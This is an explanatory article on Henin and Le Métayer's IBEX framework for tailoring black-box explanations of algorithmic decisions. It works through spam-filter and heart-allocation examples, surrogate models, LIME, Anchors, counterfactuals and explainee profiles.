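# Henin and Le Métayer's multi-layered framework for tailored black-box explanations (IBEX)

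## Why different people need different explanations of the same decision

IBEX (Interactive Black-box Explanations) is a prototype program that explains the decisions of other programs. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer built it at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, as part of a framework they developed between 2019 and 2021. The framework applies to software that makes or supports decisions about people or cases, and it uses only that software's inputs and outputs.

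Existing methods for explaining such software left a gap in how they served the person asking, which Henin and Le Métayer (2021) set out to fill in *A Multi-layered Approach for Tailored Black-Box Explanations*. Explanations come in different forms and go to people with different goals, so a tool that always returns one kind will not suit all of them. Henin and Le Métayer let people make requests at whatever level of abstraction suits their expertise and motivation (the "multi-layered" part), so a patient can get an answer without using statistical terms. They rightly call this "a first step", since a better way to ask does not guarantee a more useful answer.

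### The basic concepts, in a spam filter

An *algorithmic decision system* is software that makes or supports decisions about people or cases, whether or not it uses machine learning. A spam filter is a convenient first example because almost everybody has one and its output takes only two values. Spam filters are relatively harmless, but the paper *Algorithmic Decision Systems in the Health and Justice Sectors* lists other uses that strongly affect people's lives and rights, including job and loan applications, medical diagnosis, choice of treatment, legal advice and court decisions.

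Henin and Le Métayer used a spam filter as an example when they presented IBEX on 9 July 2020, at a workshop that Etalab, the French government's open-data unit, ran for public bodies. In their slides, available in Etalab's *ami-ia-2-atelier-3-9-juillet-2020* (2020), the filter marks a one-line greeting signed "Clément Henin, PhD student at Inria" as spam.

If Henin asks why the filter caught his greeting, he is the *explainee*, the person who receives an explanation, and he wants a *local explanation*, an account of this one decision. The manager of a company's mail service may not care about one lost greeting and may ask instead what the filter treats as spam in general. The manager needs a *global explanation*, an account of the system's behaviour over a whole population, which in the slides is a dataset of emails. Henin and Le Métayer write E for the *scope*, the set of inputs that an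 explanation is about. E holds a single email in Henin's case and the entire dataset in the manager's. The two explanations can differ, since a long signature might explain why the filter caught Henin's greeting but have almost nothing to do with most of the spam it catches.

Henin and the manager can both treat the filter as a *black box*, a system that one studies only through its inputs and outputs. Outsiders often have no choice. The company that sells a filter may guard its code as a trade secret, and it has another reason to do so because spammers who knew the rules could write messages to get around them. Even access to the code would not always help, since a large neural network consists of millions of numerical weights, and nobody can work out the reason for a decision by reading them. Black-box methods are also practical because the same method can work for a neural network, a hand-written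 list of rules or a points system.

Studying a black box in this way assumes that someone can feed it inputs of their own choosing and see the results. A person whose loan application has failed can rarely do this, and has only one decision about one case. So even "black-box" explanation usually depends on an operator, a regulator or a court allowing at least this much access.

Researchers also differ in what else they assume is available. In a doctoral thesis on explaining single predictions, Laugel (2020) assumes no knowledge of the system and no access to its training data. Henin and Le Métayer assume slightly more access, in the form of a dataset that represents the population. This dataset helps with *sampling*, the step that chooses or creates the inputs for the black box. With other people's emails, for example, one can assemble test messages that look like real ones.

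Once the black box's outputs have been collected, one way to explain them is to fit a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the black box. One surrogate in the slides is a single rule that labels a message spam if its signature has more than 20 characters and not spam otherwise. This rule is easy to understand, but it is only an imitation. The real filter might ignore the signature's length and respond instead to something correlated with it, such as the word "PhD".

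A *counterfactual explanation* is a version of the case, changed as little as possible, that would have received a different decision. One can be built from the slides, where the same greeting signed "Alan Turing" passes the filter. If Henin only wanted to get his message through, this would help him more than the rule would, but it would be of little use to the mail manager.

### Three correct answers about a red car

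Before Henin and Le Métayer's slides, the workshop's introduction makes the general point with a question that has no software in it. Why is this car red? The slide gives three answers:

- because it reflects light with a wavelength of 655 nanometres;
- because someone painted it red;
- because nobody painted it blue.

All of these answers are correct and compatible, but they suit people who know different things and want to find out different things. A technician matching paint can use the wavelength. An owner who left a white car in the street overnight wants to hear about the painter, not the physics. The remark about blue, which sounds like a joke, would help a fleet manager whose other cars are all blue and who is really asking "why red and not blue?" Each answer would be useless to someone who needed one of the others. Etalab concludes on its slide that explanations are ALWAYS contextual.

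The same kinds of answers apply to the spam filter. Its internal score for the message crossed a threshold, its developers trained it on emails that users had reported, and the message would have passed with a shorter signature. An outsider can check the claim about the signature by sending another email, but cannot recover the threshold or the training history from any number of test emails. The black-box setting therefore rules out some good answers from the start, and tailoring is limited to those that remain.

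The car example shows that one question can need several answers, but it doesn't show that different people need different answers. A single owner could ask about the wavelength, the painter and the missing blue paint in one afternoon. Giving each occupation its own explanation would overlook these differences in purpose. Henin and Le Métayer avoid this by recording a person's objective separately from their profile (roughly, their expertise and role).

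### The same decision in a hospital

A higher-stakes example is the system that the Agence de la biomédecine, the French public agency responsible for organ transplants, uses to allocate donor hearts. The workshop organisers used it as their worked example of who needs which explanation. According to Etalab's slides, there are about 800 candidates and 500 transplants a year.

The agency developed the system and wants explanations that expose bugs and help improve it. Young doctors and interns want to understand the system for their own information. Transplant doctors want to know how it works so that they can adapt the care they give, and they also look for faults. Some doctors opposed the system because it kept them from prioritising patients as they wished. Such a doctor would probably ask harder questions than a colleague with the same training who merely wants to work with the system.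 The example includes no external auditor, but one would presumably ask about the whole waiting list, for instance whether similar patients fare alike in different regions. The patient would want to know why this heart went to someone else.

The explanations available in 2020 were much narrower than that. The slides mention lectures and online documents for doctors and nurses, but nothing for patients. Nobody could contest a decision at the time, according to the slides.

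Patients and doctors need more than the scoring formula, which the agency has more or less published. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that tracks automated decision-making, describes the algorithm as transparent and fairly understandable: younger patients get more points, poor compatibility between donor and recipient lowers the score, and doctors can look up the score online. Yet a patient cannot learn from the formula alone how their case compared with that of the person who received the heart. The formula also does not reveal mistakes in the data. AlgorithmWatch reports that the French court of auditors praised the system in 2019 but warned that patient data was often erroneous. A doctor would be more likely to catch such an error in a local explanation, which picks out the facts behind one patient's score, than in a general description of how scoring works.

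Sources disagree about who decides which patient receives a heart. According to the workshop slides, the allocation is automatic and irrevocable, although a doctor may refuse the heart on a patient's behalf. According to AlgorithmWatch, doctors decide on the basis of the score. A patient who wants an explanation would first have to find out whom to ask.

The other obvious alternative to tailoring, giving everyone the fullest explanation available, can produce explanations that are too long for some people to use. A surrogate with more rules can follow the black box more closely, but with enough rules it becomes too long for a patient. A rule list short enough for the patient may hide the cases an auditor is looking for.

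Fuller explanations can also help people manipulate the system. According to the slides, those with an interest in doing so include patients who want to receive a heart sooner and some doctors who want to favour the patients they consider most urgent. An explanation that shows a patient what would have changed the result also shows a doctor which entry to exaggerate. Letting explainees state their own needs does not remove this risk, because nobody who plans to cheat will say so.

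The examples of the car, the filter and the hospital make it plausible that a single explanation cannot serve everybody, but they do not show whether people understand more or decide better with a tailored one. The idea also predates the 2021 chapter, whose bibliography includes a 2019 paper by Arya and colleagues titled *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. Henin and Le Métayer's contribution must therefore be their method for turning a person's request into an explanation, which they developed in stages.

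### From a classification of methods to IBEX

The work grew out of Henin's doctoral project, "Explainability of Algorithms", in PRIVATICS, Inria's privacy research team. Le Métayer and Claude Castelluccia supervised the project, according to Henin's web page. At first, the intended readers were other researchers, and the work had little to do with the people who would receive the explanations.

The research report *Towards a Generic Framework for Black-box Explanations of Algorithmic Decision Systems* came first and aimed to make existing explanation methods easier to compare and classify. In a later version, *Towards a Generic Framework for Black-box Explanation Methods (Extended Version)*, Henin and Le Métayer (2019) describe these methods using two components, sampling and generation. Generation turns the queried inputs and their outputs into an explanation. They define both components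 formally, build a taxonomy on them, and show how to express each method from the literature in these terms.

They took a paper with the same title, without "Extended Version", to the Explainable AI workshop at IJCAI 2019, a large international conference on artificial intelligence, in Macau that August. In *CFP*, the workshop's call for papers, Miller (2019) described the field's aim as designing methods and tools that enable people to understand decisions made by AI. A taxonomy of methods serves that aim only indirectly, by helping the people who build the tools.

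The work soon turned to the people receiving explanations. By September 2019 Henin was giving a talk in Montreal on a "Generic Framework for Interactive Black-box Explanations". The paper that names IBEX, *A Multi-layered Approach for Interactive Black-box Explanations* (2020), followed on the French open archive HAL. According to its abstract, a system that explains interactively must be generic enough to handle a wide range of questions from people with different levels of expertise. The framework had begun as a way of sorting methods, but could now serve as the basis for a program that produces explanations on request. In the paper, Henin and Le Métayer added the layers through which people express their needs, and a prototype, which they applied to "a variety of case studies".

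Henin and Le Métayer (2020) presented the underlying generic framework in *A Generic Framework for Black-box Explanations* on 10 December 2020 at the International Workshop on Fair and Interpretable Learning Algorithms, part of the IEEE Big Data conference. The workshop accepted peer-reviewed papers of four or ten pages (FILA 2020, 2020), and theirs is a full-length paper of ten pages. The 2021 chapter cites it.

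That chapter, *A Multi-layered Approach for Tailored Black-Box Explanations*, was the opening paper in the workshop on explainable deep learning and AI at ICPR 2020, a pattern-recognition conference (ICPR 2020). The conference took place online in January 2021, and Springer published the proceedings that year, with the chapter on pages 5 to 19, according to dblp's *ICPR 2020* (2021). "Tailored" has replaced "Interactive" in the title. The abstract now puts more emphasis on letting explainees express their needs in the most convenient way, and it mentions two case studies instead of the HAL abstract's "a variety".

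Henin's 2021 thesis is titled *Expliquer et justifier les systèmes de décisions algorithmiques* ("Explain and Justify Algorithmic Decision Systems"). By then, he and Le Métayer had begun to write about justification as well as explanation. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanation, which describes how someone or something reached a decision, from justification, which gives reasons intended to make the decision acceptable.

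## How an explanation is computed from inputs and outputs

Henin and Le Métayer describe sampling and generation with a few symbols, which they define in the slides that Etalab published:

- $F: X \to Y$ is the black box, a function from inputs to outputs. For the spam filter, $X$ contains all possible emails and $Y$ contains two values, spam and non-spam.
- $D$ is the dataset that represents the population, here a collection of emails.
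- $E$ is the scope: $\{x_e\}$, the one case in question, for a local explanation, and $D$ for a global one.

Sampling starts from $E$, often uses $D$ as well, and returns a list $S$ of inputs, which can be new ones that appear in neither $E$ nor $D$. The program runs $F$ on each input in $S$, and generation turns the resulting pairs $(s, F(s))$ into an explanation. The framework does not require $D$ to be the training data for $F$, and this causes problems for counterfactuals.

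### Sampling: which emails to send

In the slides, $x_e$ is Henin's signed greeting. The simplest way to sample is to keep this email and add a copy without the signature, which requires no dataset. If the copy passes the filter, something about the signature mattered, but two emails are not enough to determine what. The result might not be specific to Henin's signature, since a filter trained mostly on signed mail could behave oddly on any unsigned message.

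The slides also show a version that uses the dataset $D$. It takes the signatures from three emails in $D$ ("Alan Turing", "Claude Shannon" and, in lower case, "frank rosenblatt") and attaches each one to Henin's greeting. The new emails are artificial, but each ends as a real email might. They also vary the signature instead of just removing it, so the generation step can use differences in length and capitalisation.

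Samples that resemble the population are useful mainly because they make the explanation more relevant. A classifier can behave almost arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data, so an explanation built on such inputs may describe behaviour that no user will ever encounter.

Realistic samples, however, can fail to separate the effects of features that occur together. If every long signature in the dataset includes a job title, realistic samples can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the title. Testing this would require an odd email, perhaps one with a very long name and no title. Swapping signatures is a compromise, because it breaks the link between the message and its signature but leaves each signature intact. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* describes similar options for logic-based explanations: querying the model on sampled inputs, using its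 training data, or mixing the two.

*Honey, Tell Me What's Wrong* (2023) presents Therapy, a method for explaining text classifiers when no dataset is available. Therapy generates its own texts to probe the classifier. The information it gave about the features the classifier used was competitive with the results of methods that had input data.

### Generation: fitting rules to four answers

The filter marks Henin's own email and the "frank rosenblatt" version as spam, and lets the other two through. Henin and Le Métayer explain these four outputs with a surrogate model made of rules. They judge it by its simplicity, which they measure as the number of rules, and by its fidelity, the share of samples on which the surrogate $g$ agrees with the filter:

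$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{|\{s \in S : g(s) = F(s)\}|}{|S|}$$

The slides compare the rule about signatures of more than 20 characters (the "length rule") with a "length-or-capitals" surrogate, which also labels an email as spam if its signature has no capital letters.

| Signature | Characters | Filter | Length rule | Length-or-capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clément Henin, PhD student at Inria | 35 | spam | spam | spam |
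| Alan Turing | 11 | non-spam | non-spam | non-spam |
| Claude Shannon | 14 | non-spam | non-spam | non-spam |
| frank rosenblatt | 16 | spam | non-spam | spam |

The length rule fails only on "frank rosenblatt", so its fidelity is 75%. Adding the condition about capitals raises fidelity to 100% but makes the explanation less simple, because it adds a second rule.

Labelling every email spam would already give 50% fidelity here, and the length rule gets only one more email right. Fidelity also depends on the mix of samples. If one real signature in a hundred had no capitals, and the filter otherwise followed the two-rule surrogate, the length rule would be right about 99% of the time on realistic mail, and few people would bother with the second rule. Fidelity measures how often the surrogate agrees with the filter, even where the filter is wrong. Henin's greeting is not spam, but the filter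 labels it spam, so a perfectly faithful surrogate must do the same.

Four samples are also far too few to single out one explanation. The rule "spam unless the signature is exactly two capitalised words" is not in the slides, but it fits all four emails as well. So does the slides' own length rule with a lower threshold, "spam if the signature has more than 15 characters". If the program may choose the threshold freely, the trade-off in this example disappears. The result therefore depends on which rules the program may use as well as on what the filter does.

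More sampling can settle this particular contest. Two further emails, signed "John Maynard Keynes" and "alan turing", would be enough to tell the three perfect surrogates apart:

| Surrogate | John Maynard Keynes | alan turing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 characters, or no capitals | non-spam | spam |
| Anything but two capitalised words | spam | spam |
| More than 15 characters | spam | non-spam |

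Of course, the filter could follow none of these rules, and other rules would fit the six emails too.

Counting rules is also a crude measure of simplicity, since "exactly two capitalised words" can be written as one rule or two. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers commonly used a model's size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, as a stand-in for its complexity. None of the work it reviewed had measured how long people took to understand an explanation.

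### Three known methods in the same two steps

Three well-known methods that the 2021 chapter cites show how sampling and generation describe existing work.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains single predictions. To explain an email, it samples by deleting random selections of words and running the black box on what is left. Generation then fits a linear model, which gives each word a weight for or against "spam". LIME chooses the surrogate $g$, from a family $G$ of simple models, that solves

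$$\underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}(F, g, \pi_{x_e}) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $F$ near $x_e$. For linear models it is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(F, g, \pi_{x_e}) = \sum_{z \in S} \pi_{x_e}(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_{x_e}(z) = e^{-d(x_e, z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

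In this formula, $F(z)$ is the black box's probability of spam for sample $z$ (or just 1 or 0), $z'$ records which of the original words $z$ still contains, and $d$ is a distance. The weight $\pi_{x_e}(z)$ shrinks as a sample gets further from the original, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly. For text, the penalty $\Omega$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ words, so $K$ is a hard limit on length. This is the same trade-off as in the spam rules, except that errors on nearby samples count for more.

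LIME's sampling limits which explanations it can produce. LIME deletes words but never changes their capitalization, so it could not reveal that the filter penalizes lower-case names. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with images, where LIME hides patches of the picture. No combination of hidden patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

The same three researchers later replaced the linear model with an if-then rule. An *anchor*, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define it in *Anchors*, is a rule $A$ that holds for $x_e$ and is almost enough on its own to fix the output:

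$$P\bigl(F(z) = F(x_e) \mid A(z)\bigr) \geq \tau$$

The probability is over sampled cases $z$ to which the rule applies, and $\tau$ is 0.95 in their experiments. Among rules that meet this condition, the method prefers the one with the largest *coverage*, the share of samples to which a rule applies. For a model that predicted whether loans would go bad, one anchor was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For tabular data, sampling keeps the fields named in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a real record, much as the spam example uses real signatures.

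Anchors fits the two-step description less neatly than LIME does because it alternates between sampling and generation. It starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and draws more samples for the candidates that look promising. The Alan Turing Institute points out that this repeated querying takes a lot of computation. Anchors also has to divide continuous quantities into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

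Counterfactual search returns a changed case instead of a surrogate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the input $x'$ that solves

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(F(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_e, x')$$

where $y'$ is the output that the person wants. The squared term penalises a candidate that misses $y'$, and $d$ penalises one that is far from the original. In practice they solve for $x'$ repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$. For the distance they suggest

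$$d(x_e, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_{e,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the features and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies in the dataset. A change of 500 euros then counts for little in a column of incomes that vary by thousands. This distance also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

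In the framework's terms, sampling produces the candidates for the search, and generation keeps the one closest to the original input that gives the desired output. Despite its title, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" by Wachter and colleagues uses an optimiser that relies on gradients, which describe how $F$'s output changes with tiny changes to its input. Someone who sees only "spam" or "non-spam" does not have these gradients and needs a different search.

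With this common description, one can ask which step makes two methods disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME and Anchors can use the same samples, in which case any difference between their explanations comes from the generation step. In their example, a classifier of film reviews, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", which a reader might wrongly apply to "not good". The anchor "not, bad" clearly applies only when both words are present. One could also keep LIME's linear model and replace its word deletion with realistic substitutions. The description does not rank the methods, but it makes it easier to compare their practical demands, such as how many queries a method makes and whether it needs a dataset.

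### Where the steps go wrong

Sampling can produce inputs that could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The dataset codes race as 0 or 1. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4. In a second set of results, every race value was 0, but two students now needed impossible grade averages, one of −1.6 and the other of 8.4. Wachter and colleagues write that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as from a close one.

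Impossible inputs can still be useful. To test an anchor for the label "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of a dog in the image and replaced the rest with other pictures, including underwater scenes and a human body. The network still predicted "beagle" with high confidence. A developer would want to know that the network doesn't need the dog's legs to make this prediction.

Surrogates can also fail with no sign of a problem in the output. If "frank rosenblatt" had not been in the sample, for example, the length rule would have scored 100%. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight. Wachter and colleagues found that local surrogates could give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there was only one variable. Both may be right, since more samples average out random noise but do not determine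 how large the neighbourhood should be.

A more basic test of an explanation method is to apply it to a black box simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A good method should recover that black box. LIME failed this test on continuous data in the experiments in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022).

However, unstable explanations are not always the method's fault. Two similar people can get different explanations because they are near different boundaries of the black box, as Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. Stability is also a poor target on its own because, as they add, a method that gave everybody the same wrong explanation would be perfectly stable.

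Henin and Le Métayer's chapter cites a criticism of counterfactuals from another paper by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019). A classifier sometimes has small regions where no training example supports its output, and a counterfactual in such a region reflects a quirk of the model. The paper calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example and the classifier's output stays the same along the whole path. ("Supported" is a better word, because the path gives no reason to accept the decision.) Since nobody can check every point on a path, Laugel and colleagues approximate the path with a chain of closely spaced samples.

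Laugel and colleagues then searched the neighbourhood of each test case for unsupported counterfactuals. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one nearby. The highest figure came from ProPublica's data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the counterfactuals in a neighbourhood were unsupported. To test how often search methods return unsupported counterfactuals, they also ran three existing methods on the cases most at risk. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the resulting counterfactuals were supported, and the lowest share on any dataset was 63%, on a small dataset of iris flowers. The problem is real, but the 81% overstates how often a defendant would get an unsupported counterfactual. They also sampled the neighbourhoods uniformly at random, so the samples probably included combinations of features that no defendant has.

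A better choice of samples can fix some of these problems. It can exclude impossible values, such as a race of 0.3, and add the emails that distinguish between rival rules. It can also reduce the number of unsupported counterfactuals, most simply by using the nearest correctly classified training example with the desired output as the counterfactual. That example is supported by definition, but it may be much further from the original case than an invented one, and in a hospital it would be another patient's record.

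This remedy needs the training data, which an outsider usually lacks. A dataset $D$ that only resembles the population can make a counterfactual look plausible, but it can't show that anything in the training data supports it. Laugel and colleagues concluded that using the training examples still seems necessary until better methods exist. Sampling also can't make up for a surrogate of the wrong form. If the filter reacts to a combination of length and capitals, a single length threshold will misclassify some emails no matter how many the program sends.

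## How a recipient's needs shape the explanation

Explaining the filter's decisions requires choosing which emails to send to it, what kind of surrogate to fit and how many rules to allow. An engineer could make these choices, but a patient or the manager of a mail service usually couldn't, and may not want to. Henin and Le Métayer therefore let recipients state their requests at different levels of abstraction, from a plain description of their situation to technical settings.

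Suppose the mail manager writes, "I run the mail service and want to know whether I can rely on this filter." An engineer asks for 500 emails with swapped signatures and a surrogate with at most two rules. Both requests must become instructions for sampling and generation. The engineer's request is nearly in that form, but for the manager the program has to choose the emails, the type of surrogate and the limit on its length.

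The right level depends on motivation as well as expertise. The engineer who has lost one email on a busy morning may prefer to ask a plain question, as the manager does. An auditor might also start with a plain question and turn to the settings only if the answer looks odd.

Whoever writes the translation from plain requests to settings decides what lay people get, and lay people would have difficulty noticing a bad choice. If the program allowed them only one rule, the manager could get the rule about signatures of more than 20 characters and never learn that the filter also catches names in lower case. Showing the rule's fidelity of 75% would be a useful warning, but the manager would then have to learn what fidelity is, which plain requests were supposed to make unnecessary.

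### Focus, profile and objective

Henin and Le Métayer call the explainee's situation the *context of explanation*. In the slides that Etalab published, it has three parts:

- **Focus:** local or global.
- **Profile:** technical expert, domain expert, auditor or lay user.
- **Objective:** improve, trust, challenge or action.

Choosing one value for each part gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 possible contexts. A few are less obvious, such as a lay user who wants to improve the system. A patient who spots a wrong age in their own file fits that description.

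The focus translates directly into the scope $E$: one case or the whole dataset. The profile and objective have no such symbol, so someone has to judge what they imply for the computation. Henin's blocked greeting is a good case to try this on. The focus is local and the profile is lay user throughout, and only the objective changes. (These translations are illustrations, not IBEX's own rules.)

- For *action*, which presumably means finding out what to do to get a different result, the program could vary only what Henin controls and return the closest version that passes. He might learn to sign with just his name.
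- For *challenge*, he might suspect that the filter dislikes accents. The program could then send the same email from "Clement" instead of "Clément". If that one passes, he has grounds for a complaint.
- For *trust*, it could take real greetings similar to his from the dataset and report how many of them the filter blocks.
- For *improve*, it could add strange emails that no real person would send, since these may expose faults that ordinary mail does not.

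The recipient's objective can change which emails the program samples. Their profile would more often change the form of the answer. A technical expert could get two rules with their fidelity, for instance, while a lay user could get a single example.

Henin and Le Métayer illustrate their approach by applying IBEX, which they describe as a proof of concept, to two case studies. Such illustrations can show that a program can translate a request into an explanation, but not that the recipient understands more than they would have with a standard explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) sets a much higher bar by requiring a good explanation to be correct and to measurably help any representative of its target group understand. Helping any representative is demanding for a group as mixed as lay users, which includes both retired accountants and teenagers.

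The context also leaves out time. Etalab's workshop opened with five questions about an explanation: why, for whom, what, when and how. The objective, profile and focus cover the first three and the computation determines how, but none of them covers when. In the French system for allocating donor hearts, the doctor on duty gets a phone notification when the system offers a heart to a patient. That doctor presumably needs something very short then, and could use a much longer explanation of the same offer a week later. The focus, profile and objective might be identical both times. *In Terms of Explainability* includes adaptable timing among its requirements, alongside adaptable scope. Adding timing to the context would be easy, but even a choice between "now" and "later" would double the 32 contexts to 64, and each would need a sensible translation.

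### Roles and expertise

Henin and Le Métayer write that their four profiles are consistent with two earlier taxonomies of explainees, one of them in a survey by Arrieta and colleagues, but simpler for pragmatic reasons.

The other taxonomy comes from Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, who argue that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is interpretable. Their model sorts people by what they do in relation to the system. The heart allocation system has somebody in nearly every role, and most of them have an obvious counterpart among the IBEX profiles:

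| Role in Tomsett and colleagues' model | In heart allocation | Nearest IBEX profile |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | the Agence de la biomédecine | technical expert |
| Operator, who enters inputs and receives outputs | the doctor who registers a patient | domain expert |
| Executor, who decides using the outputs | the doctor who accepts or refuses a heart | domain expert |
| Decision subject | a patient on the waiting list | lay user |
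| Data subject, whose data helped to build the system | any past patient whose records the agency used | lay user |
| Examiner | nobody listed in Etalab's example | auditor |

IBEX's list of recipients merges operators with executors and has no separate category for data subjects. But operators and executors can need different explanations. A doctor registering a patient wants to know which entries matter, while a doctor answering the phone wants to know why the system picked this patient for this heart. The recipient's objective can distinguish some of these requests, but not all.

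A person's role alone does not show what they know. A cardiologist who needs a heart transplant is a decision subject like any other patient, but an explanation written for the typical patient would waste their time. IBEX describes the cardiologist better, as a domain expert who wants to challenge a decision.

The profiles are flawed because "auditor" is a job and the other three describe what someone knows, so an auditor with a doctorate in statistics fits two of them. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises earlier frameworks for a related confusion between expertise and needs. Developers probably know the most about machine learning and need detail about single cases and features for debugging, but an auditor with far less expertise may want the same detail. IBEX can accommodate this auditor because the choice of objective is separate from the profile. *Beyond Expertise and Roles*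 also objects that role-based frameworks treat roles as fairly static, but this criticism applies less to IBEX because the same person can return with a different objective.

Later work has not always separated a recipient's role from their goal. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides stakeholders into developers, operators, validators and subjects, which is close to IBEX's list, and rates each group's knowledge. Doctors, for example, count as operators with high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge. It also assigns goals to each group. Developers debug and improve the model, while subjects such as patients want to understand, contest or trust decisions. A patient looking for an error, such as the wrong age in their file, would therefore have a goal assigned to developers.

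### Who wants what from the heart allocation system

At the July 2020 workshop, participants from public bodies, including the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court) and the national mapping agency, got a worksheet for analysing who needed explanations of their own systems. Heart allocation was its completed example. The exercise did not test IBEX, and Henin's web page lists heart allocation and interactive explanations as separate research topics.

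The worksheet has seven possible objectives, against IBEX's four. The last column below is a rough match between the two lists.

| Objective on the worksheet | Who has it, in the heart example | Nearest IBEX objective |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy curiosity or get information | doctors, especially interns and young doctors | none |
| Learn about the field | blank | none |
| Make a decision, or gain trust in the system | transplant doctors, who want to adapt their care | trust |
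| Contest decisions | "not possible at present" | challenge |
| Find bugs or improve the system | the agency and transplant doctors | improve |
| Manipulate the system | some doctors, and patients | action, in part |
| Justify the outputs to someone else | blank | none |

Patients appear only once in this table, as people who might manipulate the system. But there are more candidates than hearts, so many patients with no such intention also have reason to want an explanation. The entry for contesting decisions records that no procedure exists, though people may still want one. A designer who took the table as a full list of needs would build a tool with nothing for patients, and others could then mistake that omission for evidence that patients never needed an explanation.

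The blank in the last row is also surprising, because a doctor whose patient has just missed out on a donor heart will often have to tell that patient why. The doctor makes the request, so the profile would be domain expert, but the explanation has to make sense to a lay user, and a single profile can't express both. The doctor could request two explanations, one for each reader, and would then at least know what the patient was going to read.

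Some of the other requests fit the three-part context easily. An intern who wants to know how the system works could ask for a global explanation as a domain expert, with trust as the closest match for the objective. An engineer at the agency who is investigating a bug is a technical expert whose objective is to improve the system. The engineer might start with one strange score before looking at the whole population.

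The patient's request sounds the simplest but is harder to meet, because "Why did the heart go to someone else?" concerns at least two people. If the black box $F$ takes one patient and one donor and returns a score, a local explanation can account for the patient's score but not for the result, which also depends on the other patients' scores. One could instead define $F$ as the whole allocation, with a donor and the full waiting list as input and the chosen patient as output. Explaining this version can answer the question, but only by using other patients' medical data, which a careless explanation would disclose.

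The second definition also makes fidelity nearly useless to this patient. If 300 people are waiting when a heart arrives, a surrogate that predicts "no heart" for all of them is right about 299, which gives it a fidelity of 99.7% even though it doesn't explain any of the decisions.

The usefulness of a counterfactual also depends on the patient's objective. Younger patients get more points, so a counterfactual search might find that the patient would have received the heart if they had been ten years younger. This is a useless and rather cruel answer to a patient who asks "What can I do?" But it could help a patient who wants to challenge the decision, because they can check whether the hospital entered the wrong year of birth and denied them the heart as a result.

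### When the objective is to cheat

Etalab's worksheet treats gaming, cheating and optimisation as one objective. IBEX has no such objective, so the closest one a cheat could choose is *action*. A patient who asks what would raise their score may intend to change their health or only their file, and the black box cannot distinguish the two because it receives only the file. Facts that others can easily verify, such as age, are fairly safe to mention in an explanation, but a finding that only the treating doctor records is riskier.

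Interaction adds to the risk because users can combine the answers they receive. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (not the paper by Arya and colleagues with the same main title), warn that people can use interactive explanations to steal a model or to game it. If a score were a weighted sum of ten medical values plus a constant, eleven well-chosen queries would reveal the whole formula. A bank with a secret credit score has more to lose from such theft than the heart allocation system, whose formula is already more or less public.

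The bank could limit the number of questions, but this would also hurt honest people. Someone trying to show that a decision was wrong may need to ask several, just as Henin would need more than one email to find out whether the accent, the job title or the length of his signature was the cause. Profiles alone offer no protection, because anyone can claim to be an auditor. A hospital could check who is asking, but a doctor who wanted to favour a patient would pass the check.

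## How the framework compares with other work, and what explanation leaves out

Like IBEX, other programs of its time adapted explanations to the person asking. These programs differ mainly in who adapts the explanation and what they can change. In IBEX, explainees describe their situation, and the program chooses the samples and the form of the answer. Other designs leave more of these choices to a programmer or to the explainee.

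### Who adapts what

Programmers who use a toolkit have to adapt the explanations themselves. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) compares AI Explainability 360, Alibi and InterpretML, open-source libraries that each collect several explanation methods. AI Explainability 360 includes LIME and counterfactuals, Alibi includes Anchors, and InterpretML also has models simple enough to need no separate explanation. The right choice depends on the type of data, the kind of model and the format of explanation wanted. A data scientist knows these things, but a patient would have to learn what an anchor is before asking for one. IBEX is meant to let people make plain requests without learning such terms, although such a program could still use a toolkit's methods to carry them out.

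BETA, which Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, gives the explainee one choice. It produces global explanations with a surrogate that has two levels of rules. The outer rules divide people into groups, such as smokers who do not exercise, and the inner rules describe how the black box decides within each group. Explainees can name the features that interest them, and BETA then forms the groups from those features alone. If they name none, a feature they care about might not appear in the explanation.

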